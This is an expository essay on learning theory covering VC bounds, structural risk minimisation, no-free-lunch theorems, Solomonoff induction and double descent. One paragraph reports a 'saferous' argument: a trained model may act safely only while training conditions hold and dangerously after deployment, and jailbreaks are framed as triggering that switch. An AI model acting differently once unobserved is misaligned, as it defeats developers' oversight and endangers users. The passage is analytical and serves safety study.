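Halving the gap between training error and error on new data takes four times as many examples, and keeping the gap the same when a large VC dimension doubles takes about twice as many. *Non-asymptotic estimates of the minimal risk in statistical learning* (Wu and Yang, 2026) presents the modern bound on the expected largest gap, a constant times √(d/n), where d is the VC dimension and n is the number of examples. This bound removes a logarithmic factor from Vapnik's older version. These are worst-case figures, and Sterkenburg cites experiments from 1992 in which much smaller samples were enough.

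### One parameter, unlimited capacity

The number of adjustable parameters is not always a good measure of capacity. For polynomials it works, because a higher degree means more coefficients and a higher VC dimension. But consider the family of classifiers that label a number x good when sin(αx) is positive and bad when it is negative. This family has only one parameter, α, but its VC dimension is infinite.

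Suppose the points 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001 are labelled good, bad and good, and the sine must be positive for good and negative for bad. Setting α = 101π works, because the sines of 10.1π, 1.01π and 0.101π are positive, negative and positive. For any other labels, α is π times a total that starts at 1 and increases by 10 if the point 0.1 is bad, by 100 if 0.01 is bad and by 1,000 if 0.001 is bad. The same method works for any number of points in this pattern. A sine curve can therefore fit random labels perfectly, so the shopper can't learn anything about new mangoes from a perfect fit.

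Functions with many coefficients can also form a class with a low VC dimension. Ten polynomials of degree fifty have 51 coefficients each, but ten functions cannot produce all sixteen labellings of four points, so the VC dimension of the class is at most 3. The bounds depend on how many labellings the class can produce, not on how complicated its individual functions look. According to Sterkenburg, Vapnik concluded that Occam's razor is misleading if it means choosing the explanation with the fewest free parameters.

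For neural networks, capacity grows with the number of weights. Wu and Yang cite results showing that the VC dimension is roughly the number of weights times the number of layers, up to a logarithmic factor. Sterkenburg and colleagues note that this makes the bounds vacuous for modern deep networks, so the success of these networks needs another explanation.

### Where the excess risk comes from

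A small generalisation gap doesn't make a model good, since a model can be equally bad on old and new mangoes. Its excess risk is the amount by which its true risk exceeds the Bayes risk, R*. Let f* be the best model in the class, f_ERM a model with the lowest empirical risk in the class, and f̂ the model that training actually returns. Then

$$R(\hat f)-R^*=\underbrace{R(f^*)-R^*}_{\text{approximation}}+\underbrace{R(f_{\text{ERM}})-R(f^*)}_{\text{estimation}}+\underbrace{R(\hat f)-R(f_{\text{ERM}})}_{\text{optimisation}}$$

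Suppose the Bayes risk for mangoes is 0.10 and the best straight line has a true risk of 0.16. The line with the fewest mistakes on the sample has a true risk of 0.21, and gradient descent on the hinge loss stops at a line whose true risk is 0.23. The approximation error is then 0.06, the estimation error 0.05 and the optimisation error 0.02.

More data reduces the estimation error but not the approximation error that comes from allowing only straight boundaries. Allowing curved boundaries can reduce the approximation error, but it usually raises the estimation error, because a richer class has more ways to fit noise. The optimisation error can be negative, since a line that makes more mistakes on the sample may do better on new data.

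The VC bounds limit only the estimation error. Choosing a class with a low approximation error takes some knowledge of mangoes.

### Trading fit against capacity

Structural risk minimisation (SRM), which Vapnik and Chervonenkis introduced in 1974, automates part of this choice. The shopper lists several classes in advance, usually in order of increasing capacity. She then divides the acceptable chance of failure among them, so that bounds for all the classes hold at once. With k classes and equal shares, each gets δ/k. SRM picks the model that minimises

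$$\hat R_S(f)+\varepsilon_{i(f)}$$

where i(f) is the first class on the list that contains f, and ε is the bound on the gap for that class.

Suppose there are 1,000 examples and three nested classes, and she wants 95 percent confidence overall. The finite-class bound gives these penalties:

| Models in the class | Lowest empirical risk | Penalty | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.20 | 0.060 | 0.260 |
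| 10,000 | 0.14 | 0.084 | 0.224 |
| 10¹² | 0.12 | 0.127 | 0.247 |

Empirical risk minimisation (ERM) on the largest class would choose the model with an empirical risk of 0.12. Structural risk minimisation (SRM) chooses the one with 0.14, because the largest class's lower empirical risk doesn't make up for its larger penalty. The sum of empirical risk and penalty is also an upper bound on the chosen model's true risk, at the stated confidence.

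The guarantee for structural risk minimisation applies only if the list of function classes is chosen before sampling. In *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor*, Sterkenburg (2026) considers someone who looks at the sample, writes down a function that fits it perfectly and adds a class containing only that function. Structural risk minimisation would then select that function at almost no penalty, but the guarantee would not apply.

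### Does this justify Occam's razor?

Occam's razor is the advice to prefer simpler hypotheses. The computer scientist Pedro Domingos argued in 1999 that learning theory cannot support this advice in general, because for every domain where the simpler hypothesis predicts better, there is another where it predicts worse. Sterkenburg accepts this about single hypotheses but defends a preference for simple classes of hypotheses, where a class is simpler if its VC dimension is lower.

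His argument has two premises. The first is that the guarantees of uniform convergence require a class of finite capacity and are stronger when the capacity is lower. The second is that one should want these guarantees. He concludes that one should keep the class simple. Neither premise assumes that the best classifier is simple, so the argument would hold even in a market where ripeness followed a very complicated rule.

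Taken to the extreme, the advice would mean using a class with only one model, which would leave nothing to learn. The shopper's existing beliefs about mangoes must limit how far she simplifies. Engineers who turn to machine learning because they know little about a domain may have no good reason to choose any small class.

The sequel therefore extends the argument to SRM. Someone who wants to search a class too rich for ERM can still get weaker guarantees, but must accept a somewhat worse fit to the training data in exchange for simplicity. Sterkenburg admits that he has not fully proved this premise. He proves that ERM cannot provide the relevant learning guarantee for any class of infinite VC dimension, but he does not rule out every other method.

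John Norton (2021) rejects simplicity as a general guide to truth. In *Simplicity as a Surrogate*, he argues that when an appeal to simplicity works, it stands in for facts about the domain. If we find a single track of bird prints on a beach, we infer one two-legged bird rather than two one-legged birds hopping in step. If tracks criss-cross the whole beach, we infer many birds, although a single bird would be the simpler hypothesis. Norton argues that in both cases we rely on what we know about birds.

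He makes the same case about fitting curves, where whether the true curve counts as simple depends on the scale. He generated data from the straight line y = x, with a little noise, and then replaced x with z = arcsin(x), which turns the line into y = sin(z). No polynomial in z of finite degree equals that curve, so someone who starts with straight lines and works up through the degrees will never reach it. The order in which to try curves also depends on the facts. Nineteenth-century astronomers fitted a parabola to a new comet first, then an ellipse, and then a hyperbola if the ellipse also failed, because they knew that comets have very elongated orbits. No general ranking of curves by simplicity would have led them to start with a parabola.

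Sterkenburg's argument may be circular. SRM's guarantee is stronger when a good model lies early in the list of classes, so penalising later classes might amount to assuming that the world is simple. He cites a comparison by Bargagli Stoffi, Cevolani and Gnecco (2022) in which the bounds favoured SRM when the data came from a simple class and ERM when they came from a complex one.

Sterkenburg replies that structural risk minimisation (SRM), which favours models from earlier classes in a nested sequence, is likely to pay off. He considers 100 nested classes with VC dimensions from 1 to 100 and compares guarantees at 95 percent confidence. If class 25 contains the best model, the error term in SRM's guarantee is about 44 percent smaller than the one for empirical risk minimisation (ERM) on the largest class. If only class 100 contains it, SRM's term is about 2 percent larger. SRM has the smaller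 term when the best model first appears in any of 95 of the 100 classes. If the good models are only in late classes, the user will probably notice, because SRM will return either a model from an early class with a high empirical risk or a model from a late class. The user can then start again with different classes.

The reply answers the charge that SRM must assume a simple world, but it doesn't answer Norton's point about scales. Polynomials of a given degree have the same capacity in z as in x, because rescaling only relabels the points along an axis. The guarantees are therefore equally strong for both lists, and the theory gives no reason to prefer either. Sterkenburg agrees that the theory can't settle which list to use. His argument supports putting the classes in some order and penalising the later ones, which is a much weaker principle than what most people mean by Occam's razor.

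Norton and Sterkenburg also disagree about how to classify the case for preferring simple hypotheses. Norton thinks starting with them is good advice for searching, since they are easier to handle and refute, but he calls this merely pragmatic. Sterkenburg grants that his own argument is partly pragmatic, but he still counts it as a justification of method because the goal is accurate prediction rather than convenience.

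### A good guarantee for a bad class

With a low-capacity class and a large sample, ERM probably finds nearly the best model in the class, but that model may be poor. The no-free-lunch theorems imply that no class contains a good model for every possible market. However, it is easier to detect a bad class than to confirm a good one. Suppose the best-fitting line gets 30 percent of 1,000 mangoes wrong. The line with the lowest true risk must then also get at least 30 percent of them wrong. Applying Hoeffding's inequality to that single line gives 95 percent confidence that its true risk is at least about 0.26.

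This calculation doesn't involve the size of the class, so a high training error is informative even for a network with billions of weights, provided the optimiser has come close to the minimum. A low training error is informative only if something limits the capacity of the class. Wu and Yang prove a more general version that also covers unbounded losses, such as squared error with Gaussian noise.

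The 95 percent describes how often the procedure succeeds over many possible samples, not the probability that the shopper's particular line is close to the best. Calculating that probability would require a further assumption about which lines were plausible to begin with.

All of this applies only to mangoes from the distribution that produced the sample. Norton's polynomials in z illustrate this limit. They fit well between x = 0 and x = 0.9, where he had generated data, but failed as soon as he extended them beyond that range. If the stalls replaced a fifth of their mangoes with a variety that a line always misjudged, a true risk of 0.1 would rise to 0.28, provided the line's error on the rest stayed the same. Neither the training error nor the error on a test set from the old market would reflect this increase.

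The shopper can cause such a change herself by acting on her predictions. The philosopher Kevin Kelly objects to this way of defending Occam's razor because it concerns passive prediction, while people act on their beliefs and their actions can alter the distribution. If she buys every mango that her line marks as good, the stallholder may start choosing fruit for its colour and softness alone.

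## Why data alone cannot settle a prediction

The guarantees for empirical risk minimisation (ERM) apply to a model class chosen in advance. With enough mangoes, the shopper can be confident that her line is nearly the best straight line for the market. But a simple counting argument shows that she can't determine from the mangoes alone whether she should use a straight line.

### Restrictions and preferences

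No prediction about an unseen case follows from data until the learner adds an inductive bias. This bias can be a restriction or a preference, a distinction Sterkenburg and colleagues take from Tom Mitchell's 1997 textbook. A restriction bias rules out some functions from the start, as the shopper does when she allows only straight boundaries. A preference bias keeps all functions available but ranks them, and the ranking decides between functions that fit the data equally well. Structural risk minimisation has a preference bias, because when two models fit equally well, it picks the one from the class with lower capacity.

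The difference matters when the bias is wrong. If the true boundary is curved, a shopper who can only use straight lines won't find it however many mangoes they examine, but one who merely prefers straight lines will switch to a curve once it fits sufficiently better.

### Three observations on nineteen points

Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, prove that some bias is unavoidable. Their example is a function f that takes a whole number from 0 to 18 and returns a number in the same range. We observe, without noise, that f(4) = 4, f(8) = 8 and f(11) = 11, and must predict f(0).

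A function of this kind is a list of 19 entries, each of which can be any of 19 numbers. The observations fix three entries and leave sixteen free, so 19¹⁶ functions fit the data, or about 288 quintillion. Requiring f(0) = 0 fixes one more entry and leaves 19¹⁵ functions, or about 15 quintillion. Requiring f(0) = 7, or any other possible value, leaves the same number. The functions that fit the data therefore split into 19 equal groups, one for each possible value of f(0), and the same is true at every other unseen input. In general, with n inputs, k possible outputs and m observations, kⁿ⁻ᵐ functions fit the data, and kⁿ⁻ᵐ⁻¹ of them take any given value at any given unseen input.

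This is a simple version of the no-free-lunch theorems. Any rule that predicts f(0) from the three observations, however clever, has to give the same answer for all 19¹⁶ functions, so it is right for only one in 19 of them.

Most people would still guess f₁(x) = x, which gives f(0) = 0. A competitor is

$$f_2(x)=x+(x-4)(x-8)(x-11)\pmod{19}$$

where "mod 19" means taking the remainder after division by 19. The added product is zero at 4, 8 and 11, so f₂ also fits all three observations, but f₂(0) = 9.

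The size of a function class doesn't settle the choice between f₁ and f₂. Learning theory seems to favour f₁ because it is one of only 361 straight lines in this setting, while there are 130,321 polynomials of degree up to three. However, f₂ also belongs to a class of 361 functions, those of the form x³ − 4x² + ax + b. Fitting straight lines works well and fitting this other class works badly if f₁ is the true function, and the reverse holds if f₂ is. The second class looks contrived, since Ebtekar and colleagues built it from the leading terms of f₂. But they ask why it looks contrived to a reader when the straight lines do not. The three observations can't be the reason, because both classes fit them.

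Even a severe restriction on f may not settle the prediction. Suppose we knew that f was a polynomial of degree at most three, which excludes all but 130,321 of about 2 × 10²⁴ functions. Nineteen of these polynomials fit the observations (multiply the product in f₂ by any number from 0 to 18), and each gives a different value for f(0), so f(0) could still be any of the 19 values. A fourth observation would leave only one polynomial. A preference for the lowest degree would pick f₁ without another observation, but low degree is not a reliable guide in general. The function that returns 0 for inputs below 10 and 10 for the others is easy to describe, yet no polynomial of degree below ten matches it, because it is zero at ten inputs.

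Testing on held-out data doesn't remove the problem. Suppose we draw functions at random from those that fit the training data, check each on two further inputs, and keep the first that passes. This takes 361 draws on average, and the function we keep still has only a 1 in 19 chance of being right at any input we haven't checked.

### Hume's sunrise and Goodman's emeralds

The philosopher David Hume argued in the eighteenth century that the sun having risen every day so far does not logically imply that it will rise tomorrow. The past success of such inferences does not justify them either, unless we already assume that the past is a guide to the future. The counting argument is an exact version of Hume's first point for a world with finitely many cases.

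Nelson Goodman's "new riddle of induction" adds a difficulty that f₂ illustrates. Call a thing "grue" if it is green and examined before a certain future date, or blue and not examined before then. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, so "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" fit the evidence equally well, but they disagree about emeralds not examined before the date. The definition of "grue" mentions a date, but a person who grew up with "grue" and its counterpart "bleen" (blue if examined before the date, otherwise green) would need a date to define "green", so the date is not a reason to dismiss "grue". Even someone who is sure that past patterns will continue must therefore decide which patterns to extend.

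Ebtekar and colleagues apply the riddle to training AI systems. Let E be any condition that holds throughout training and fails once people use the system, and call a response "saferous" if it is safe while E holds and dangerous otherwise. Developers who train a model on safe responses have also trained it on saferous ones. Most jailbreaks (prompts that get a language model to ignore its safety training) can be seen as introducing such a condition.

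### The argument that all algorithms are equally unjustified

The counting result is the starting point of a sceptical argument about machine learning:

1. Any rule that turns data into predictions needs a bias to beat chance on some targets, and it then does worse than chance on others.
2. Data cannot justify the bias, because they fit just as well with targets on which the bias misleads.
3. A learning algorithm has no more justification than its bias.
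4. So all learning algorithms are equally unjustified, and minimising empirical risk is no better than maximising it.

The argument that data alone cannot settle a prediction rests largely on theorems David Wolpert proved in the 1990s. In *The Implications of the No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Meta-induction*, Wolpert (2021) counts only errors on inputs outside the training set, to separate generalisation from memory. Suppose a market has ten kinds of mango, a shopper has tasted eight, and each kind is always good or always bad. There are four possible combinations of good and bad for the other two kinds. Whatever she predicts, she gets both right in one case, one right in two cases and neither right in one. Her average error over the four cases is one half, even if she chose her model because it was wrong about all eight kinds she tasted.

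This average gives all four cases the same weight, which amounts to assuming that the tasted mangoes carry no information about the others, so all methods do equally badly. Other weightings can also be called "uniform". After three good mangoes in a row, the chance that the next is good is 1/2 if we treat every sequence of good and bad mangoes as equally likely, but 4/5 if we treat every overall proportion of good mangoes as equally likely.

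Wolpert answers that his results don't depend on the uniform weighting. Loosely speaking, there are "as many priors" (ways of weighting the targets) that favour algorithm A over algorithm B as the reverse. But counting priors also requires deciding how much each one counts, so the same objection applies to the priors. He also objects to the weighting by proportions because, he says, thousands of experiments in statistical physics contradict it. That objection is reasonable for anyone who already generalises from experiments, but it can't help to show that no such generalisation has an advantage.

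A weaker result holds without any weighting of targets. For every algorithm that takes only data, there is a target on which it fails and some other algorithm succeeds. This rules out a universal learner and supports the claim that every algorithm needs a bias, but it does not show that all algorithms are equally good.

### Justification relative to a model class

Philosophers of machine learning have also replied that the sceptical argument misdescribes most algorithms by treating them as procedures that take only data and so must have a bias built in. ERM needs a model class as well as data, and Bayesian methods need a prior. The bias comes in as a separate input, and we can ask how well the method does with whatever class it receives.

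The earlier guarantees apply here. Suppose the best of the 1,000 models in the earlier example has a true risk of 0.10 and the worst has 0.90. With 1,000 examples and a margin of 0.073, we can be 95 percent confident that minimising empirical risk returns a model with a true risk of at most 0.246, and that maximising it returns one with at least 0.754. The same reasoning works for any class and any distribution, as long as the examples are drawn independently from that distribution. Anyone with reason to believe that the class contains a good model therefore has reason to minimise empirical risk, and nobody has found a comparable argument for maximising it.

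This is compatible with the no-free-lunch theorems. If a fair coin had decided the verdict for each of millions of kinds of mango, nearly all of the 1,000 models would have a true risk close to 0.5. ERM would still find a model nearly as good as the best of them, but the best would be little better than the worst.

The reply justifies the step from a class and a sample to a model, but not the choice of class. Ranking the members of a universal class, which always contains a good model, still requires a justification because, as Ebtekar and colleagues point out, the ranking rules out overfitting only if it happens to suit the problem. The reply also fits neural networks less well, since much of their bias lies in which of many well-fitting functions the optimiser reaches, and nobody specifies that explicitly as an input.

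The shopper can defend her choice of straight lines with what she knows about how fruit ripens, without appealing to a general principle that nature is uniform. People usually defend inferences this way in practice. Every inference needs some assumption, but it doesn't follow that they all need the same one. However, she learned how fruit ripens from earlier observations, and drawing conclusions from those also required assumptions. If we keep asking what justifies each assumption, we soon reach Hume's problem of induction, which is not specific to machine learning.

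### Learning the bias from earlier tasks

Engineers often defend a bias by arguing that it worked on earlier problems, so it should work on a new one. Some systems learn their bias from a series of tasks, which is called meta-learning.

Ebtekar and colleagues show that the counting argument also applies to a series of problems. Suppose each problem has its own function from 19 inputs to 19 outputs, and we eventually learn each function completely. If we number all the possible functions, the series is itself a function from a problem's position to the number of its solution. We have seen this function's values at some positions and want to predict its value at the next. By the same count, each of the 19¹⁹ possible functions is the solution to the next problem in an equal share of the continuations. This is still true after a thousand solved problems, unless we assume beforehand that later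 problems resemble earlier ones.

Selection on past inputs does not by itself prepare a population for new ones, even though evolution appears to have produced good learners from nothing. In the paper's toy model, each creature in an infinite population has genes that fix a function from 19 inputs to 19 outputs. The creatures receive one input each day, and those whose output equals the input survive. The inputs on the first three days are 4, 8 and 11. If all functions were equally common at the start, only one in 19 of the survivors passes a test on a new input on the fourth day, the same fraction as would have passed it before any selection.

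Suppose that half the original creatures compute straight lines and the other half compute random functions. One in 361 of the first half survives three days, compared with one in 6,859 of the second, so straight lines make up 95 percent of the survivors. About 95 percent of all survivors also pass on the fourth day. If survival had depended on matching f₂ instead, the first three days would have gone the same way, but only about 0.3 percent of the survivors would pass on the fourth, far below chance. Selection can strengthen a bias already in the population, and whether this helps depends on the environment.

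Real evolution did not start from a uniform mixture. Ebtekar and colleagues point out that molecules can arrange themselves into simple computing devices, so functions that small circuits can compute turn up more often than others.

### Competing with every program

A learner who can't show that her predictions will be accurate may still be able to show that they won't be much worse than those of the other predictors she observes. The philosopher Gerhard Schurz defends this weaker aim as an answer to Hume. Wolpert disputes that it justifies induction in the full sense, but he agrees that the no-free-lunch theorems don't rule it out. The theorems compare algorithms in isolation, whereas a learner who observes other predictors and combines their predictions can have guarantees about how well she does compared with them.

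One way to combine them is a weighted mixture. Suppose the data are a sequence x of zeros and ones, and each predictor νᵢ gives a probability for every next bit. Multiplying these gives νᵢ(x), the probability it assigned to the whole sequence, and its total log loss L is the logarithm of 1/νᵢ(x). Give each predictor a positive weight wᵢ, with weights that sum to at most 1, and let the mixture ξ(x) be the weighted sum of all the νᵢ(x). None of the terms is negative, so ξ(x) is at least wᵢνᵢ(x) for every i. Taking logarithms gives

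$$L(\xi,x)-L(\nu_i,x)\le\log_2\frac{1}{w_i}$$

The left-hand side is the mixture's regret, which is its total loss minus that of predictor i. If predictor i has a weight of 1/1,024, the mixture's total loss over the whole sequence is at most 10 bits more than the predictor's. This bound holds however long the sequence is and wherever it comes from.

In 1964, Ray Solomonoff in effect proposed mixing all computer programs, giving shorter ones more weight. Leonid Levin later made the idea mathematically precise. A program that takes 200 bits to write in a suitable code has weight 2⁻²⁰⁰, so the mixture's regret against it is at most 200 bits. We can get the same mixture by taking a universal computer, which can run any program, feeding it coin flips in place of a program, and recording how often its output begins with a given sequence x. This method is called Solomonoff induction, and *A Philosophical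 Treatise of Universal Induction* (Rathmanner and Hutter, 2011) defends it as a "gold standard" for prediction.

Solomonoff induction also has a bias, towards sequences that short programs can predict, so it is not the universal learner that the theorems rule out. Most sequences have no program much shorter than themselves, and on those its guarantee is nearly worthless.

### Short relative to what one already has

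Ebtekar and colleagues want to justify this bias without claiming that the world is simple. They propose to favour programs that are short relative to the information the learner already has, which they call her information vantage point. Their illustration is the text of *Hamlet*. Someone who starts from nothing has to write out the whole play, but someone with an internet connection needs only a short command to download it, and someone who knows the play by heart needs only its title. In the formal version, the universal computer can look things up in a store of background information, q, and the mixture becomes M^q. Their main theorem compares M^q with any rival predictor μₚ, where p is the rival's code:

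$$L(M^q,x)-L(\mu_p,x)\;\le\;MI^q(p:x)+c$$

Here c is a constant that depends only on the choice of universal computer. The term MI^q(p : x) is the mutual information between the rival's code p and the data x. It is the number of bits by which the mixture's loss on x would fall if p were added to the background information. A rival can therefore do much better than M^q only if its code contains information about the data that the learner lacks.

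A program that contains next year's football results would easily beat the mixture at predicting them, but nobody can write it now. A second theorem implies that if an engineer generates a predictor from a 1,000-bit script, her background information and any amount of randomness, the predictor's code will on average contain at most about 1,000 bits of additional information about the data. Mutual information is also a better measure here than program length. A program with a huge table of random numbers is very long, but the table carries almost no information about the data, so the mixture still predicts about as well as the program.

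In the 19-point example, we can easily write a program that settles on f₁ after the first observation. We have no comparable way to arrive at f₂ before seeing all three observations, because we would have to write their equivalent into the program. Counting the functions leaves out this difference, but the difference doesn't show that f(0) is 0. M^q may still predict badly, and the claim for it is only that no method within our reach would do substantially better.

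### Objections to universal induction

No computer can run Solomonoff induction, and an argument by the philosopher Hilary Putnam shows why more computing power would not help. For any computable predictor, we can construct a sequence by computing the predictor's probabilities for the next bit at each step and choosing a bit to which it gave a probability of at most one half. The predictor loses at least one bit per step on this sequence. Yet a program generates the sequence, so another computable predictor gets every bit right. Therefore, no computable predictor can perform nearly as well as every other on all sequences.

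Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff induction*, uses this to argue against the claim that the mixture is optimal. The mixture was attractive because it does nearly as well as any method people could use, but if people can only use computable methods, they cannot use the mixture. Levin's version also allows programs that may stop producing output, partly to avoid this conflict, but Sterkenburg argues that a more general form of Putnam's argument defeats it too. He adds that if we defend the mixture as reliable for all computable sources, we assume that nature produces only computable sequences, an assumption that is hard to assess.

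Ebtekar and colleagues concede that the mixture is an idealisation. A computable approximation can compete with programs that are both short and fast, but its running time grows exponentially with the length of those programs. A program length of 100 bits multiplies the running time by about 10³⁰.

The theorem also covers only log loss, where a predictor can hedge by giving probabilities. If the learner must commit to a yes or a no, as the shopper does when she buys a mango, then on some sequences the mixture's more probable answer is wrong every time. On those same sequences, one of two very short programs, always saying yes or always saying no, would be right at least half the time. Ebtekar and colleagues doubt that such sequences occur naturally, because constructing them requires incomputable information, but they do not yet have a general bound for other losses.

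A further objection is that length depends on the language. A programmer could design a language in which f₂ is a single symbol and f₁ takes several lines. Ebtekar and colleagues note that any prior amounts to a preference for short descriptions in some language. The usual defence is that the choice stops mattering in the long run, because a program for translating between two languages has a fixed length. This defence helps little on small samples. The full table of a function on 19 points holds about 81 bits, so if the translator takes 100 bits, the guarantee does not limit which function counts as shorter. Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, argues that the defence fails even for large samples, because no computable approximation behaves like the ideal in the long run. Neth's argument implies that defenders must accept either dependence on language or a method that nobody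 can use.

Ebtekar and colleagues reply that all the languages a learner knows belong in her background information, where a short pointer can pick out any of them. Her circumstances then determine the language, so she makes no arbitrary choice. But this doesn't fully answer Goodman, because people who had grown up with "grue" would start from different background information. On a small sample, the theorem would support their predictions about emeralds as well as it supports ours.

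## How networks can fit noisy data perfectly and still predict well

A large neural network can represent so many functions that the counting argument applies to it almost unchanged. Huge numbers of weight settings fit the training sample perfectly and give different predictions for new cases, yet training usually finds one that predicts well. An experiment on random labels is strong evidence against the idea that the optimiser can reach only a small part of the function class, which might have allowed the capacity bounds to explain this success.

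### Training on random labels

In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) replaced the label of each of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images with one of the ten labels chosen at random, so one frog might be labelled a truck and another a ship. They then trained standard image classifiers with the same settings they had used for the true labels. A network can do well on the random labels only by memorising them.

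| Network | Weights | Test accuracy, true labels | Training accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 1,649,402 | 85.75% | 100% | 9.78% |
| Small AlexNet | 1,387,786 | 76.07% | 99.82% | 9.86% |
| Fully connected, three hidden layers | 1,735,178 | 52.39% | 100% | 10.48% |

All three networks also fit the true labels perfectly. With random labels, training took only slightly longer, and test accuracy fell to 10 percent, the same as guessing. The networks could also fit images whose pixels were pure noise. ImageNet has about 1.28 million training images in 1,000 classes. A larger Inception network reached 95.2 percent training accuracy on these images with random labels, although nobody had adjusted its settings for the task.

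Zhang and colleagues also randomised only some of the CIFAR-10 labels. As the share of random labels increased, the training error stayed at zero while the test error rose steadily. The networks therefore learned the remaining pattern while memorising the random labels.

The memorising is less surprising given the number of weights. The paper proves that a two-layer network with 2n + d weights can produce any set of outputs for n inputs of d numbers each. For the cropped CIFAR-10 images, 2n + d is 102,352, and the small Inception network has 16 times as many weights.

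Regularisers, such as penalties on large weights, don't explain the good predictions either, because the results in the table come from training without them. Adding a weight penalty and randomly cropped copies of the images raised Inception's test accuracy on true labels from 85.75 to 89.05 percent. This gain is useful but small compared with the gap between 85.75 percent and the 10 percent expected from guessing.

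### Why the usual bounds fail

With random labels, the small Inception network has a generalisation gap of about 0.90. Because a capacity bound holds for every distribution, any valid bound for this network and sample size must allow a gap that large, so no such bound can explain why the gap is only 0.14 with true labels. Counting only the functions the optimiser can reach doesn't change this, because the optimiser also reached functions that fit the random labels.

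Noise creates a further problem. Let q be the Bayes risk, and suppose that training returns a model f̂ with zero empirical risk. Then

$$R(\hat f)-\hat R_S(\hat f)=R(\hat f)\ge q$$

If 10 percent of outcomes are noise, the gap between training error and test error stays at least 0.1 whether the learner trains on twenty mangoes or twenty million. Uniform convergence bounds shrink towards zero as the sample grows, so they cannot apply to a learner that always fits noisy data perfectly.

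However, a model with a gap of 0.1 can make excellent predictions. If its true risk is 0.101, it is almost as good as the Bayes-optimal predictor. Sterkenburg and colleagues call this benign interpolation, where interpolation means fitting every training example exactly, including the noisy ones. They stress that it contradicts no theorem, because the classical results don't determine what happens when the capacity is too large.

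### Double descent

Textbooks used to teach that test error follows a U-shaped curve as capacity grows, because small model classes miss patterns and large ones fit noise. In *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off* (2018), Belkin, Hsu and colleagues extended the curve past the interpolation threshold, the point at which the class becomes large enough to fit every training example. Test error peaked near the threshold and then fell again, typically below the bottom of the U. They named this shape double descent, though *Classical Statistical (In-Sample) Intuitions Don't Generalize Well* (2024) traces the first observation in neural networks to 1996.

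In their clearest experiment, Belkin and colleagues used a weighted sum of N random waves as the model and fitted the weights by least squares to 10,000 images of handwritten digits from the MNIST collection. When several sets of weights fitted perfectly, they chose the one with the smallest norm (the square root of the sum of the squared weights). The model first fitted the training images perfectly at N = 10,000, where it was useless at classifying new images. As N grew further, it became more accurate than the best of the smaller models, and the version with infinitely many waves did best. The error of a network with one hidden layer, trained on 4,000 digits, followed a similar curve as the network grew. Its threshold for a perfect fit was about 40,000 weights, or about 50 hidden units, which is one weight for each combination of example and class.

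The peak arises because a model at the threshold can fit the sample in only one way, even if that fit is extreme. Suppose the price of a crate doesn't depend on softness, and two crates with softness 0.50 and 0.52 happen to sell for 29 and 31 euros. The only straight line through both points rises by 100 euros per unit of softness, and it predicts 79 euros for a crate of softness 1. If the class also contains curves, many of them pass through both points, and some are much gentler than the line. Belkin and colleagues gave a similar demonstration with ten data points. Increasing the number of random features from 40 to 4,000 cut the norm of the perfect fit from about 695 to about 159, and the fitted curve looked smoother.

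A larger class of models is not always better, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out. It helps only if the learner picks well among the additional fits. Many networks also never reach the threshold. Belkin and colleagues estimated that fitting ImageNet perfectly might take around a billion weights, more than many ImageNet networks had, and they considered the old U-shaped curve the better guide in such cases.

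Curth, Jeffares and van der Schaar (2023), in *A U-turn on Double Descent*, object that the horizontal axis of some of these plots mixes two quantities. One of Belkin's experiments used decision trees, which sort cases into groups called leaves using a series of questions. The curve first shows a single tree with more and more leaves. Once the tree fits perfectly it can't grow, so the rest of the curve shows averages of more and more full-grown trees. When Curth and colleagues varied only the number of leaves, the error followed an ordinary U or levelled off, and when they varied only the number of trees, it only fell. They could move or remove the peak by switching earlier from adding leaves to adding trees.

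A similar switch occurs with the waves at N = n. Beyond that point, the minimum-norm rule still fits only n independent quantities, and additional waves just improve the features from which it builds them. Curth and colleagues therefore replace the number of parameters with an effective number. Each of their models predicts a weighted sum of the training outcomes, so they calculate the effective number by summing the squared weights for each new input, averaging these sums and multiplying by n. For a rule that averages the k nearest training outcomes, the result is n/k. With 10,000 examples, copying the nearest outcome uses 10,000 effective parameters, and averaging the nearest five uses 2,000. The double-descent curves become U-shaped when plotted against this number.

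The objection weakens the case that double descent refutes the old trade-off, at least for the models that Curth and colleagues studied, which do not include deep networks. Benign interpolation remains a puzzle, because the large models in these experiments still fit the training data perfectly and predict well. The effective number of parameters measures how much a fitted model averages, but it gives no guarantee about the model's true risk.

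Their analysis also suggests why statisticians rarely saw the second descent. Statisticians traditionally tested a model on fresh outcomes at the same inputs used to fit it. An interpolating model repeats the old outcomes at those inputs, so its expected squared error is twice the noise variance, however large the model is. For the crate prices, with a noise variance of 680, that error is 1,360.

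### How gradient descent chooses among perfect fits

Belkin and colleagues deliberately chose the minimum-norm fit in the experiment with waves. For linear models with squared loss, gradient descent reaches that fit automatically if the weights start at zero.

Suppose there is a single training example with input (1, 2) and output 5, and the model predicts w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. Every pair of weights with w₁ + 2w₂ = 5 fits perfectly. The gradient of the squared loss is

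$$2\,(w_1+2w_2-5)\begin{pmatrix}1\\2\end{pmatrix}$$

so each step moves the weights along the direction (1, 2), whatever the current error. From (0, 0) with a step size of 0.05, they go to (0.5, 1), then to (0.75, 1.5), and approach (1, 2) as the error halves with every step.

Starting from (3, 0), the model first predicts 3, which is 2 too low. Moving by t times (1, 2) raises the prediction by 5t, so t must be 0.4, and training ends at (3.4, 0.8). Both results minimise the training objective, with a loss of zero, but for the new input (1, 0), one predicts 1 and the other 3.4. This difference comes only from the starting point.

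In both cases, gradient descent ends at the perfect fit closest to where it began. With more examples, each step adds multiples of the training inputs to the weights, so weights that start at zero are always a combination of those inputs. Zhang and colleagues show that only one such combination fits all the labels, and that it has the smallest norm of all perfect fits. This also holds when each step uses a single random example. They solved for this fit directly, using a standard similarity measure between images, and got a test error of 1.2 percent on MNIST without any regulariser.

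"Understanding Deep Learning Requires Rethinking Generalization" warns against reading too much into the norm of a solution. Preprocessing the MNIST digits with a wavelet transform, which picks out strokes and edges, raised the norm from about 220 to 390 but halved the test error to 0.6 percent.

### Margin, flatness and gradient noise

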